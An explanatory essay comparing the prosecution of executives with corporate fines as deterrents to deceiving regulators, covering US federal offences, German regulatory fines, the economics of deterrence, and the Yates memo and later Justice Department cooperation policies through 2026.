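# Prosecuting executives or fining the company when regulators are deceived

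## What counts as deceiving a regulator, and whom can the law punish?

Deceiving a regulator means giving a public authority false information, or hiding information it has a right to, in order to influence its decision. The authority might be an aviation agency deciding whether an aircraft may carry passengers, or a medicines agency reviewing a new drug. When a company deceives a regulator, the state can punish the company, usually with a fine (entity liability). It can also punish the people who took part, with prison, fines, professional bans or damages (individual liability). Prosecutors often attempt both. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about which deters better, and the answer depends partly on what prosecutors have to prove against each target.

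Regulators are vulnerable to deceit because they rely heavily on information from the companies they oversee. The US Food and Drug Administration normally reviews a manufacturer's trials of a new drug rather than running its own. Carmakers run most of the emissions tests that the Environmental Protection Agency uses to certify their cars, and the agency repeats only a fraction of them. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. To check everything itself, an agency would need engineers and laboratories on the scale of the industry it oversees, which no legislature funds.

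The simplest way to deceive an agency is to tell it something false. In 2013 a US subsidiary of the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to giving the Food and Drug Administration false dates for stability tests, which show how long a medicine keeps. A company can also deceive an agency by withholding information. General Motors admitted in 2015 that it had failed to tell the US road safety agency about a deadly defect in its ignition switches. Or a company can rig the test, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. Every reading from a rigged test may be accurate, which makes this kind of deceit hard to find in the paperwork.

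### The American offences and the state of mind they require

Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent. An engineer who unknowingly sends an agency a wrong figure commits none of the four main federal offences described here, even if the error causes great harm.

The most relevant law is the federal false statements statute, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code. It applies to any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government's three branches, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Introduction to False Statements Instructions* (2026), which guides judges in instructing juries. The statute covers a person who "falsifies, conceals, or covers up" a material fact by a trick or scheme, makes a materially false statement, or uses a document knowing that it contains one. The ordinary maximum sentence under *18 U.S. Code § 1001* is five years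 in prison. A fact or statement is material if it is capable of influencing the agency's decision, whether or not it did. For concealment, courts generally also look for a legal duty to disclose, so a company may commit no crime by staying silent about a fact that no rule required it to report.

The accused must have acted "knowingly and willfully". "Knowingly" means that the speaker knew the statement was false. Since 2014 the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes, has accepted that "willfully" also requires the speaker to have known that the conduct was unlawful, though not which statute it broke. This is hard to prove against an employee who passed on a figure from another department.

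Obstruction covers interference with an agency's work. Section 1505 applies when a proceeding is already pending before the agency and the accused acted "corruptly", meaning with an improper purpose, which can include misleading the agency or withholding documents. Section 1519 makes it a crime to knowingly falsify or destroy records with intent to impede or influence a federal matter. It applies even if no proceeding has begun, and the maximum sentence is twenty years.

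Two or more people commit conspiracy to defraud the United States, under section 371, if they agree to obstruct a lawful function of government by deceit and one of them takes some step towards it. The Supreme Court held in *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924) that the government need not lose any money. Prosecutors must show that the accused meant to join the agreement and to obstruct the agency dishonestly. The offence suits regulatory cases well because deceiving an agency usually leads it to make a bad decision rather than lose money. Boeing settled this charge in 2021 over the 737 MAX airliner.

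Wire fraud, under section 1343, carries up to twenty years in prison but is harder to apply to lies told to regulators. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate communications such as email. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), decided under the parallel mail fraud law, the Supreme Court ruled that a state licence is not property while the regulator still holds it, so lying to an agency merely to get a licence is not enough. Prosecutors who want the heavier sentence have to identify whose money or property the scheme was meant to obtain, typically that of customers who bought the product, and connect the lie told to the agency with their loss.

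### How a company comes to have a guilty mind

All four offences depend on what somebody knew or intended, and a company has no mind. For centuries, English and American courts would therefore try the members of a corporation but not the corporation itself. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Managers of the railroad had given sugar refiners a secret rebate on freight, which federal law forbade, and the company argued that a corporation could not commit a crime. *All Stick and No Carrot* (Larkin and Seibler, 2016) recounts that the Court started from civil law, where companies already answered for the wrongs of their employees, and called criminal liability "only a step farther". The Court also reasoned that corporations carried on nearly all interstate commerce and profited from such rebates, so immunity would remove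 the only effective means of controlling them.

Under the resulting rule, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in their work and at least partly for its benefit. Courts read both conditions broadly, the lawyer Matthew Diehr explains in The Federal Lawyer (2018). The employee may have acted mainly for personal motives, and the company need not have profited. A junior employee's crime counts even if senior managers knew nothing of it and company policy expressly prohibited it.

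Larkin and Seibler, who wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation and oppose the breadth of the rule, conclude that a company can do almost nothing to escape liability for what its staff do. They compare the company to a deodand, an object such as a fallen tree that old English law punished for the injury it caused. Their account is close to right about when a court may convict, but it leaves out the prosecutor, who decides whether a court ever hears the case. The charging factors that The Federal Lawyer lists include the quality of the company's compliance programme, whether it reported the wrongdoing itself, how far up the wrongdoing went, and what a conviction would do to blameless shareholders and employees. Good controls therefore give a company a fair chance of lenient treatment, even though they are not a legal defence.

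Respondeat superior still requires one employee to have committed the whole crime, including having the required state of mind. In a large organisation, there may be no such person. People in one department may know what the test showed, and people in another may know what the company told the agency, but no one knows both.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) gave prosecutors a way round this. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the reporting duty, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court in Boston approved the instruction, reasoning that companies compartmentalise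 knowledge and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

Courts disagree about how far this "collective knowledge" doctrine reaches. Facts known to different employees can be added together fairly naturally. Intent is harder to combine, since ten employees who each meant no harm do not obviously make a company that meant harm. The Boston court looked separately for evidence that the bank had acted wilfully, and found it partly in the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. Some later courts have been more sceptical of the doctrine. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury find that a company had guilty knowledge by combining innocent pieces of information held by employees who might never have spoken to one another. Prosecutors can use the doctrine with some confidence where an offence requires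 knowledge of facts, but with much less where it requires intent to deceive.

A prosecutor who charges an executive has to show what that executive knew and intended, and can't do so by adding together what several employees knew. Some companies are therefore guilty of crimes for which no single employee could be convicted.

### How a corporate case ends

Few corporate cases reach a jury. Most end in one of the following ways.

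| Ending | Criminal charge | Conviction | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | Prosecutors file it in court | Yes | The company admits the crime, and a judge imposes a fine and often probation |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file it, then drop it later if the company keeps the terms | No | Payment, agreed facts, reforms and help with the investigation |
| Non-prosecution agreement | None, so long as the company keeps the terms | No | Much the same, but in a letter that needs no judge |
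| Civil penalty | None | No | Payment, often without any admission |
| Declination | None | No | Nothing, or repayment of the gain |

The difference between the first row and the second can matter more to a company than the size of the payment. A conviction may bar a drugmaker from federal health programmes or a manufacturer from government contracts, which would put some firms out of business. Deferral lets prosecutors obtain money and reforms without that risk, and companies will agree to a great deal to avoid conviction. In 2017, according to The Federal Lawyer, the Justice Department made eleven deferred prosecution agreements and eleven non-prosecution agreements, worth $2.7 billion in all, down from $4.6 billion the year before. Only five of the 22 exceeded $100 million. Civil penalties appeal to the government because the standard of proof is lower and many civil rules require no guilty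 intent.

These endings can be combined, but they don't resolve individuals' liability unless the agreement says so. In 2015 a subsidiary of the drugmaker Warner Chilcott agreed to plead guilty to health care fraud and pay $125 million to resolve its criminal and civil liability. Federal agents arrested its president, Carl Reichel, the same day. The Federal Lawyer presents the arrest as a sign that companies could no longer end a case just by paying. A Boston jury acquitted Reichel in 2016.

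### Germany, where a company cannot commit a crime

Germany has never adopted the corporate criminal liability that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1909. Criminal punishment there requires guilt, and guilt requires the capacity to understand that an act is wrong and to behave accordingly. Skadden's *Germany Set to Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines* (2026) explains that a company lacks this capacity and so cannot commit a crime. The state instead penalises companies under a separate law on regulatory offences, the Ordnungswidrigkeitengesetz (OWiG).

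Section 30 of Germany's *Act on Regulatory Offences* (1987) allows a fine on a company when someone in a leading position commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties, or that enriches the company or was meant to. Leading positions include board members, senior authorised representatives and others responsible for managing or supervising the business. A junior employee's offence is not enough by itself, which is the sharpest contrast with the American rule. *Reform of Corporate Fines* (2026), by SZA, describes how such an offence can still lead to a fine indirectly. If proper supervision would have prevented it or made it much harder, the manager who failed to supervise has committed an offence under section 130, and the company can be fined for that offence. The authorities can fine the company even if they bring no case against the manager, unless the law bars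 prosecution of the underlying offence.

The fine has a punitive part and a part that confiscates profit. The punitive part cannot exceed €10 million if the leading person committed a crime intentionally, or €5 million if the crime was negligent. The *Act on Regulatory Offences* also requires the fine to be larger than the financial benefit from the offence, even if that takes it above the cap. Once the authorities have imposed the fine, they cannot order a separate confiscation from the company for the same offence.

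If a board member's deliberate fraud on a regulator earned the company €300 million, German law could allow a fine of about €310 million. Only €10 million of that would be punishment, and the rest would take back the gain. Volkswagen's German fine of €1 billion in 2018 had this structure. American law lets a judge impose a larger punishment, because the maximum criminal fine can rise to twice the gain from the crime or twice the loss it caused.

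The German caps may soon rise. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), mainly implements a European directive on environmental crime, but it would also raise the caps to €40 million and €20 million. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Tighter environmental laws increase general business risks* (2026), the higher caps would apply well beyond environmental cases, including to fraud and corruption. SZA reports that the bill had not yet become law at the end of August 2026. Even at €40 million, the punitive part of a fine would be small compared with a large manufacturer's profits.

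### The question

In both countries, a case against the company is usually easier to win than a case against a person. American prosecutors need one guilty employee of any rank, and sometimes they don't need even that. German authorities must show that someone in a leading position committed an offence, but they don't have to convict that person. A case against an executive also takes longer and ties up investigators who could be working on another company. But only a person can be threatened with prison, and a fine on the company may fall on shareholders who knew nothing about the lie.

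American prosecutors already treat charging executives and charging the company as partial substitutes. Before charging a company, they consider, among other factors, whether prosecuting the responsible individuals would be adequate. The two options should therefore be compared by how much deception each prevents for the same enforcement effort. Comparing the harshest sentence for an executive with the largest fine for a company would be the wrong test, because the two penalties take different amounts of effort to obtain.

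## Why might fining the company be enough?

The economic case for punishing only the company is that a large enough fine makes cheating unprofitable, which gives the company good reason to control its own staff. The state also doesn't have to work out who knew what. Chicago school economists would fine the company and see no need for criminal prosecution, according to *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, a Corporate Crime Reporter interview with a New York University law professor who disagrees with them.

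The argument builds on a model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. In the model, someone considering an offence compares the gain with the expected penalty, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, and is deterred if the expected penalty is larger. Oded, in *Coughing Up Executives or Rolling the Dice*, gives the example of a person who could pay a $100,000 bribe to win a contract that yields $1 million. The bribe would leave a profit of $900,000, so the expected penalty must be more than $900,000 to deter it.

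### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a manufacturer can earn an extra $100 million by giving a safety agency false test results, and the agency catches one in ten companies that do this. A $100 million fine would be far too small, because a 10% chance of paying it costs the company only $10 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make the deception unprofitable. If the agency caught half of these companies, a fine over $200 million would be enough.

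By this measure, many legal limits on fines are low. If the chance of detection is 10%, the German maximum of about €110 million on a gain of €100 million has an expected value of only €11 million. The American limit is twice the gain or loss, so the maximum fine based on a gain of $100 million has an expected value of $20 million. A company that is caught usually also faces civil penalties, lawsuits and lost customers, but those costs would have to be very large for the total expected loss to match the gain.

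Economists often base the fine on the harm rather than the gain. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the false test results led to injuries worth $300 million, a 10% chance of detection would call for a fine of $3 billion. The company would then have to charge prices that cover the harm it does, and customers would stop buying products worth less to them than their full cost. But harm can be hard to estimate when the immediate victim is a regulator, because a drug approved on false data might injure thousands of people or nobody.

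### How the company passes the pressure on

Fining the company prevents false reports only if it changes what employees do. Kraakman (1998) explains in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* why companies are often better placed than the state to change this. They know their own operations and can supervise their staff directly. An outsider may find it very expensive to discover which of many employees was responsible, while the employer may be able to find out cheaply. Even a company that can't identify the culprit can train its staff better or screen new recruits.

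A company can also make lying harder or less rewarding. Arlen and Kraakman mention rules that require several managers to take part in a sensitive decision, or outside lawyers to review a document before the company issues it. A company can tie bonuses to long-run profits, which a fine would reduce, instead of this year's results. It can dismiss offenders, and it can pay more than the market rate so that employees lose more if dismissed. The manufacturer in the example might pay a second laboratory to repeat its safety tests, or hold back the engineers' bonuses until the product has been on sale for five years.

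The state doesn't need to know which of these measures would work best. It sets the fine, and the company looks for the cheapest way to avoid it. The company's better information is the best argument for relying on company liability. A court would struggle to regulate pay directly, for example, because a scheme that rewards good performance usually rewards profitable cheating too. Companies do respond to the threat of fines. Yockey notes in *Beyond Yates* (2016) that American companies routinely investigate suspected wrongdoing and often discipline or dismiss the employees involved.

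Companies also have more money than their employees. Arlen and Kraakman accept that if all employees were rational and could pay for the harm they caused, the law would have little need to punish companies. But few employees could pay even a small part of a $1 billion fine.

### When the company cannot pay enough

If the manufacturer could raise only $600 million, no fine would deter it. The largest fine it could pay would have an expected cost of $60 million, $40 million less than the gain from cheating. Threatening a fine of $1 billion or $10 billion would make no difference, since either would bankrupt the company. Coffee (1981) called this problem the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. The agency could escape it by catching more offenders, but with a fine of $600 million, it would have to catch more than one in six.

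Coffee expected the trap to be common because many corporate offences are easy to hide. Price-fixing needs the cooperation of rival companies, so many people know about it and any of them may talk. A safety violation, like most lies to regulators, can stay secret within one company, and the people it injures may never learn the cause.

Many companies can now pay a fine of $100 million, which Coffee also thought few, if any, could do. Oded reports that Siemens paid $800 million to settle American bribery charges in 2008 and that Alstom paid $772 million in 2014. The fine needed to deter a large manufacturer today is more than it can pay only when the gain is very large or detection very unlikely. This problem is much more likely with small companies. A drug developer with a single product may be almost worthless if the regulator refuses approval, in which case it has little to lose from any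 fine.

### When dismissal is the worst an employer can do

Even a company that can pay the full fine may be unable to control its staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) give an example in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. An employee can reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. Care is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $15,000. The company is liable for the whole $500,000, but the most it can do to punish the employee after an accident is withhold a year's pay of about $32,000. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which costs the employee about $970 on average. This is less than the $2,000 cost of care, so the employee takes no care.

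If the state fines the employee a further $100,000 after an accident, carelessness costs the employee about $4,000 on average, and the employee takes care. The company benefits too, although it must pay higher wages to make up for the risk of the fine. Its total cost per worker falls from $50,000 to $37,000, provided the state reduces the company's own liability by the $100,000 that the employee pays. A larger fine on the company would achieve nothing, because the company is already using the strongest penalty it has.

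Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state can take more from an employee than the employer can because it can jail people who don't pay, and someone facing jail will borrow from friends and relatives. If even that falls short, their model supports prison, as long as prison doesn't cost society too much. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise treat prison as a second-best option when an employee's limited assets or a legal cap make fines too weak.

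A manager who considers approving false test results is in a similar position. Suppose the deception would bring a $1 million bonus and has a 10% chance of discovery. If the company takes the bonus back on discovery, the manager still keeps it nine times out of ten. Dismissal would have to cost the manager another $9 million to make the deception unattractive, and few jobs are worth that much. Prison might be bad enough, but whether it deters also depends on the odds. A 2% chance of prison deters this manager only if a prison term is at least as bad as losing $50 million. If the chance is 10%, a term as bad as losing $10 million is enough.

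Obeying the law may also put the manager's job at risk. Coffee imagined a crime with a 40% chance of detection, which is too risky for the company. It may still appeal to a middle manager who otherwise has a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target. He saw this kind of pressure behind a fraud at Ford, where engineers tampered with cars during federal certification and gave the Environmental Protection Agency false emissions data. Ford paid $7 million in civil and criminal penalties. Coffee doubted that senior managers would have approved, since the company couldn't have rigged the tests for long without someone noticing. A larger fine might lead senior managers to set more realistic targets, but it wouldn't directly threaten the engineers.

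Polinsky and Shavell would fine the company less when the state also punishes its employees. This makes sense for accidents, which even a careful employee may cause, but Arlen and Kraakman reject it for deliberate wrongs. An employee can avoid punishment for lying by not lying, so a company that doesn't want the lie has no need to pay higher wages for the risk of punishment. On this view, a company whose staff deceive a regulator should face the full fine even if the culprits go to prison.

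### Why a company may prefer not to look

Heavy fines can also discourage a company from supervising its staff. Arlen (1994) identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. It arises when a company is liable for every offence its employees commit, however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring deters some offences but uncovers others, and prosecutors can use what the company finds to convict it. They can demand its records, and American companies, unlike people, have no constitutional right to withhold evidence that incriminates them.

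Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company deciding whether to monitor its employees. If it doesn't, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring would prevent two offences but leave the company worse off, even before it paid for the monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive, because monitoring adds $50 million to the expected total when each fine is $100 million, and $500 million when each fine is $1 billion.

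The result is different in another of their examples, where monitoring cuts the offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. The company then expects to pay two thirds of a fine instead of a whole one, so monitoring may be worth its cost. But the company saves only a third of a fine by preventing three offences, so it will still tend to monitor less than society would want.

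Arlen and Kraakman propose setting high penalties and reducing them for companies that monitor properly and report what they find. Suppose the fine in their first example is $100 million, but only $40 million for a company that has done both. The expected bill falls from $100 million without monitoring to $60 million with it, so the company will monitor if that costs less than $40 million. The reduction also makes the company's threat to report offences more believable, because employees might otherwise suspect that it would never report an offence it would have to pay for.

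Arlen and Kraakman would still fine a cooperative company. Companies that fail to monitor or report would pay more, but even the reduced fine would equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. Otherwise a company could meet its monitoring duties and keep paying its managers in ways that encourage lying, and a court would find those incentives hard to detect. The federal sentencing guidelines for companies, introduced in 1991, already offered similar reductions, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines gave companies poor incentives to monitor and report.

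If companies get credit for monitoring their staff, courts and prosecutors have to judge whether the monitoring was any good, and a company may buy a compliance programme mainly to show it to them. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, attributes the development of corporate criminal law to companies and their employees shifting the risk of liability between them. Credit for compliance is one way that risk can move from the company to its staff. This is a serious practical difficulty, but giving no credit is worse, because it rewards companies that don't look for misconduct.

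The remedy also relies on individual liability. Monitoring deters employees because it raises their chance of being punished, and reporting is useful largely because prosecutors can then charge the people responsible. If prosecutors accept the company's report and charge nobody, a dishonest employee has little to fear beyond dismissal.

### Who actually pays the fine

The main objection to relying on corporate fines is that shareholders pay them, while the managers who chose to deceive the regulator may lose nothing. Coffee adds that bondholders also suffer, because they are now lending to a riskier business. If the fine threatens its solvency, the company may lay off workers who had nothing to do with the offence. Where competition is weak, the company may recover some of the money by raising prices for customers, who may be the people the law was meant to protect.

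Shareholders have less reason to complain than workers do, because the deception may have raised the value of their shares. But those who sold before the discovery keep the profit, and those who bought later bear the loss. Economists can reply that a fine is meant to prevent deception, and that it does so if the risk of losing money makes owners insist on honest management. This is most plausible where the owners run the business. Arlen and Kraakman cite a count of American corporate convictions between 1984 and 1988 in which more than 95% of the companies were closely held, meaning owned by a few people.

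The reply is weaker for large listed companies, whose shareholders have little day-to-day control. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers may lie to keep their jobs and have moved on by the time anyone finds out. For example, a chief executive can approve false data to rescue a product launch and retire before the regulator discovers it. They also cite evidence that listed companies are more likely to commit crimes when their managers own less of the company. Kraakman describes an extreme case in which senior managers of a failing company deceive investors to save themselves. Making the company compensate those investors mostly moves money from one group of innocent investors to another. A fine for lying to a safety agency is easier to defend, because the lie usually endangers customers or the public, but it also does little to deter a manager who expects to leave before the lie is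 discovered.

Judges and prosecutors may also reduce a fine to limit the harm to innocent people. General Electric paid the largest fine of any company involved in the electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, but the $437,500 was about 0.1% of its profit. Coffee proposed an "equity fine", which a company would pay by issuing new shares to a fund for crime victims. Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, but it would keep the cash it needed to pay its workers. An equity fine would also ease the deterrence trap, because it could exceed the company's available cash, though not the company's value.

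### Indemnification and insurance

The managers responsible could in principle end up paying some of the cost. A company can sue former executives for the losses they caused, as Volkswagen did after its emissions fraud. The state or injured investors can also pursue executives directly. In practice, two arrangements often keep executives from having to pay.

Indemnification is a company's payment of its officers' legal costs, settlements or fines. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, allows it for officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct unlawful. An officer who knowingly lied to a regulator fails that test. But the company can pay the officer's lawyers during the case in return for a promise to repay the money if the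 officer turns out not to qualify, though by then the officer may be unable to do so.

Directors' and officers' insurance pays executives' costs when the company can't or won't, and reimburses the company when it does. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit. Many apply the exclusion only after a final court decision, so an executive who settles without admitting fraud may still be covered. The company pays the premiums, so shareholders bear this cost as well.

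Without insurance or indemnification, competent people might refuse to run a drug company because one mistaken accusation could ruin them. Polinsky and Shavell would allow both, as long as the employee's liability and the company's add up to the harm, because the parties would then weigh the benefit of reducing risk against the weaker incentive to take care. That reasoning fits accidents better than deliberate deception, where the person can avoid the risk by telling the truth.

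Directors often have still more protection against claims that they were careless. The charters of large American companies routinely waive directors' financial liability for breaches of the duty of care (Spamann, 2015, *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care*), but not for bad faith. German managers are liable without limit for simple negligence and have to prove that they acted diligently. But Wagner, in *Officers' and Directors' Liability Under German Law*, calls the system a Potemkin village because comprehensive insurance and weak enforcement remove most of the threat. Board members of German stock corporations must bear at least 10% of an insured loss themselves, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay, but they can buy separate insurance for that share.

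Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, concludes that civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on how managers behave. Criminal penalties are harder to pass on to the company or an insurer. The US law against foreign bribery forbids companies to pay fines imposed on their employees, and insurance policies generally don't cover criminal fines. A company may pay for an executive's defence and even offer a job afterwards, but the executive must still serve any prison sentence.

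## Why did US prosecutors turn to individuals in 2015, and what became of the policy?

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused American prosecutors of hardly using the threat of prison against executives, even though a company can't serve a prison sentence for them. Banks paid record sums over the mortgage investments behind the crisis, but prosecutors convicted no chief executive of a major Wall Street bank.

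Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, criticised the lack of cases against senior bankers in a 2014 essay for the New York Review of Books. The Justice Department had explained it partly by the difficulty of proving that the bankers meant to deceive anyone. Rakoff took no position on whether they had committed fraud, but he replied that a jury may treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. He partly blamed a thirty-year shift from prosecuting people to settling with companies. Prosecutors had once started with junior employees and worked upwards, but by 2014 they often let the company's own lawyers investigate and then signed a deferred prosecution agreement. The law professor Brandon Garrett reported the same year, in his book *Too Big to Jail*, that prosecutors charged no individual in about two thirds of the deferred and non-prosecution agreements he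 had collected.

The department changed its policy on 9 September 2015, in a memo from Sally Yates, its second-highest official. Many people saw the memo as a response to this criticism, according to *The Development and Evolution of the U.S. Law of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Beale, 2016).

### The Yates memo

Yates (2015), in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, gave four reasons for pursuing individuals: it deters future crime, gives companies an incentive to change their behavior, holds the right people responsible, and maintains public confidence in the justice system. Only the first two are about preventing misconduct. Beale argues that the other two were new, because they justify charging executives whether or not it deters anyone.

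Yates conceded that these cases are hard to win. Responsibility in a large company is spread across many people and levels, so prosecutors may struggle to prove that any one person had the necessary knowledge and intent. This is particularly true of senior executives, who may be far removed from the daily work in which the misconduct happened. Investigators often have to reconstruct events from millions of documents, some of them in countries whose laws restrict access. A memo couldn't change what prosecutors have to prove, so Yates tried to improve the way they gather evidence. She set out six steps:

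1. A company gets no cooperation credit (lenient treatment in return for helping investigators) unless it hands over all relevant facts about the individuals involved.
2. Criminal and civil investigators focus on individuals from the start.
3. Criminal and civil lawyers keep in regular contact, so that someone whom prosecutors can't convict may still face a civil suit.
4. A settlement with the company does not protect any individual, except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy such as the leniency programme for price-fixing.
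5. Prosecutors do not settle with the company until they have a clear plan for the related individual cases, and they record their reasons if they charge nobody.
6. Civil lawyers consider suing individuals even if those people could not pay much.

The fifth step dealt with the risk that prosecutors who waited for a company to settle would be too late to charge anyone. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, and negotiations with a large company can use up much of it.

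### How a company earns credit

The department had long told companies that wanted credit to identify who did what, but many didn't. In *Deputy Attorney General Sally Q. Yates Delivers Remarks*, a speech she gave eight months after the memo, Yates complained that defence lawyers still said in presentations that "mistakes were made" without naming who made them, and that their clients sometimes got credit anyway.

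Under the memo, a company had to disclose the facts about the individuals involved to get any credit for cooperating. A company that held back facts about one vice president, or chose not to find them out, would get no credit for the rest of its help. If a company met the condition, prosecutors would decide how much credit it deserved based on factors such as the speed and thoroughness of its investigation. They would also check what it told them against their own evidence.

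The federal sentencing guidelines give companies a large financial incentive to cooperate, and few boards would give it up to protect a colleague. Suppose a company's offence has a base fine of $100 million and nothing apart from the company's response affects its culpability score. If it neither cooperates nor accepts responsibility, the guidelines recommend a fine of $100 million to $200 million. If it accepts responsibility but doesn't cooperate, the range is $80 million to $160 million. If it promptly reports the offence, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, the range is $5 million to $20 million.

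Defence lawyers worried that companies would have to investigate everything and everyone. James Cole, Yates's predecessor, called the all-or-nothing approach impractical. Yates replied in her speech that an investigation only had to match the scale of the wrongdoing, and that a company could hand over facts as it found them. It did not have to give up confidential legal advice, decide whether anyone was guilty, or offer up a "vice president in charge of going to jail". A company that had made every reasonable effort but couldn't work out who was responsible could still get credit.

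That last concession was sensible, since sometimes no one person is responsible, but it also gave companies an excuse. Yates said prosecutors would test any such claim. She knew of no company that had refused to cooperate because of the memo, and she had heard that some were preparing "Yates binders" of relevant emails for employees the government was interviewing. Eight months after the memo, it was too soon to tell whether it would lead to convictions, and Yates said she did not expect a flurry of indictments overnight.

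### The argument for charging people first

Supporters of individual liability point out that people make every corporate decision. Arnall Golden Gregory's *The Yates Memo* (2015) quotes Marshall Miller, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, saying that "corporations do not act criminally, but for the actions of individuals." Shareholders bear most of a corporate fine, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally.

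Charging individuals also helps prosecutors get evidence against their superiors. Suppose an engineer altered test results before they went to a regulator, and prosecutors suspect that a director ordered it in a meeting that left no record. They can charge the engineer and offer a lighter sentence for testimony about the meeting. Yates gave this as a reason to focus on individuals from the beginning. A case against the company alone puts much less pressure on the engineer and may let the director influence what the company tells the government.

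This is the best argument for charging individuals first, because it addresses the main weakness of individual liability, the low chance of conviction. If testimony from subordinates raised a dishonest manager's chance of prison from 2% to 10%, a sentence one fifth as severe would deter just as well.

In 1891 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, took the opposite view and asked Congress to let it punish companies because cases against individuals weren't working. As Beale recounts, the commission said it was sometimes impossible to identify the employee responsible. It also expected juries to sympathise with employees who had broken the law for the railroad's profit rather than their own. In the New York Central case, the court fined the manager $1,000 per violation and the railroad $18,000. Beale doubts that the manager's fine alone would have deterred the company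 or its competitors.

Prison addresses the objection about small fines, but the commission's other objections still apply. The law professors Elizabeth Joh and Thomas Joo raised a similar objection in 2015, when they doubted that the memo would produce more charges. They pointed out that corporate harm often results from the acts of several people who had no criminal intent and didn't know what the others were doing. In such a case the engineer has no guilty director to testify against, and a company eager for credit for cooperating may blame the engineer. The argument for prosecuting individuals is therefore strongest when someone senior knew about the lie.

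### What became of the policy

Rod Rosenstein, who held Yates's old post in the first Trump administration, relaxed the policy on 29 November 2018. To earn credit in a criminal case, a company now had to identify only the people "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Scales Back Yates Memo Policy For Corporate Cooperation* (2018) attributes the change to concerns that the old rule could waste resources and delay settlements. Rosenstein also let civil lawyers consider whether a person could pay before seeking a judgment, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Deputy Attorney General Outlines Key Policy Revisions Focusing on Individual Accountability* (2018).

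Rosenstein presented the changes as an expansion of the 2015 policy. Insurance Journal's *Justice Department Vows to Pursue Individual Executives in Corporate Crime Cases* (2018) reports him saying that most corporate settlements would no longer shield individuals, but Yates had already said that. The real change was that companies had to name only people "substantially" involved in the misconduct. This was reasonable in that it spared them from listing every clerk who had handled a false form. But it also let companies make the first judgment about who was substantially involved, so they could leave out a clerk with a minor role who may know who gave the order.

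In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general under President Biden, restored the broader rule. To be eligible for any credit, companies again had to provide all non-privileged information about everyone involved in or responsible for the misconduct, as Jim Hamilton's blog (2021) reported. Monaco thought the 2018 wording had given companies too much discretion over whom to name.

The second Trump administration kept the emphasis on individuals but offered companies more in return for help. The Criminal Division published a new leniency policy in May 2025, and on 10 March 2026 the department extended a revised version to all its criminal prosecutors. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the only exception is the Antitrust Division's enforcement of competition laws.

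The March 2026 policy is the one now in force. It sets out three ways in which a case can end:

- **Declination.** Prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) confirms that full cooperation still includes giving the relevant facts about all the individuals involved.
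- **A near miss.** A company that cooperates and fixes the problem, but reported too late or has aggravating factors against it, can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years. It also gets 50% to 75% off the penalty and no outside monitor, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*.
- **Other cases.** Prosecutors decide what kind of settlement or charge is appropriate.

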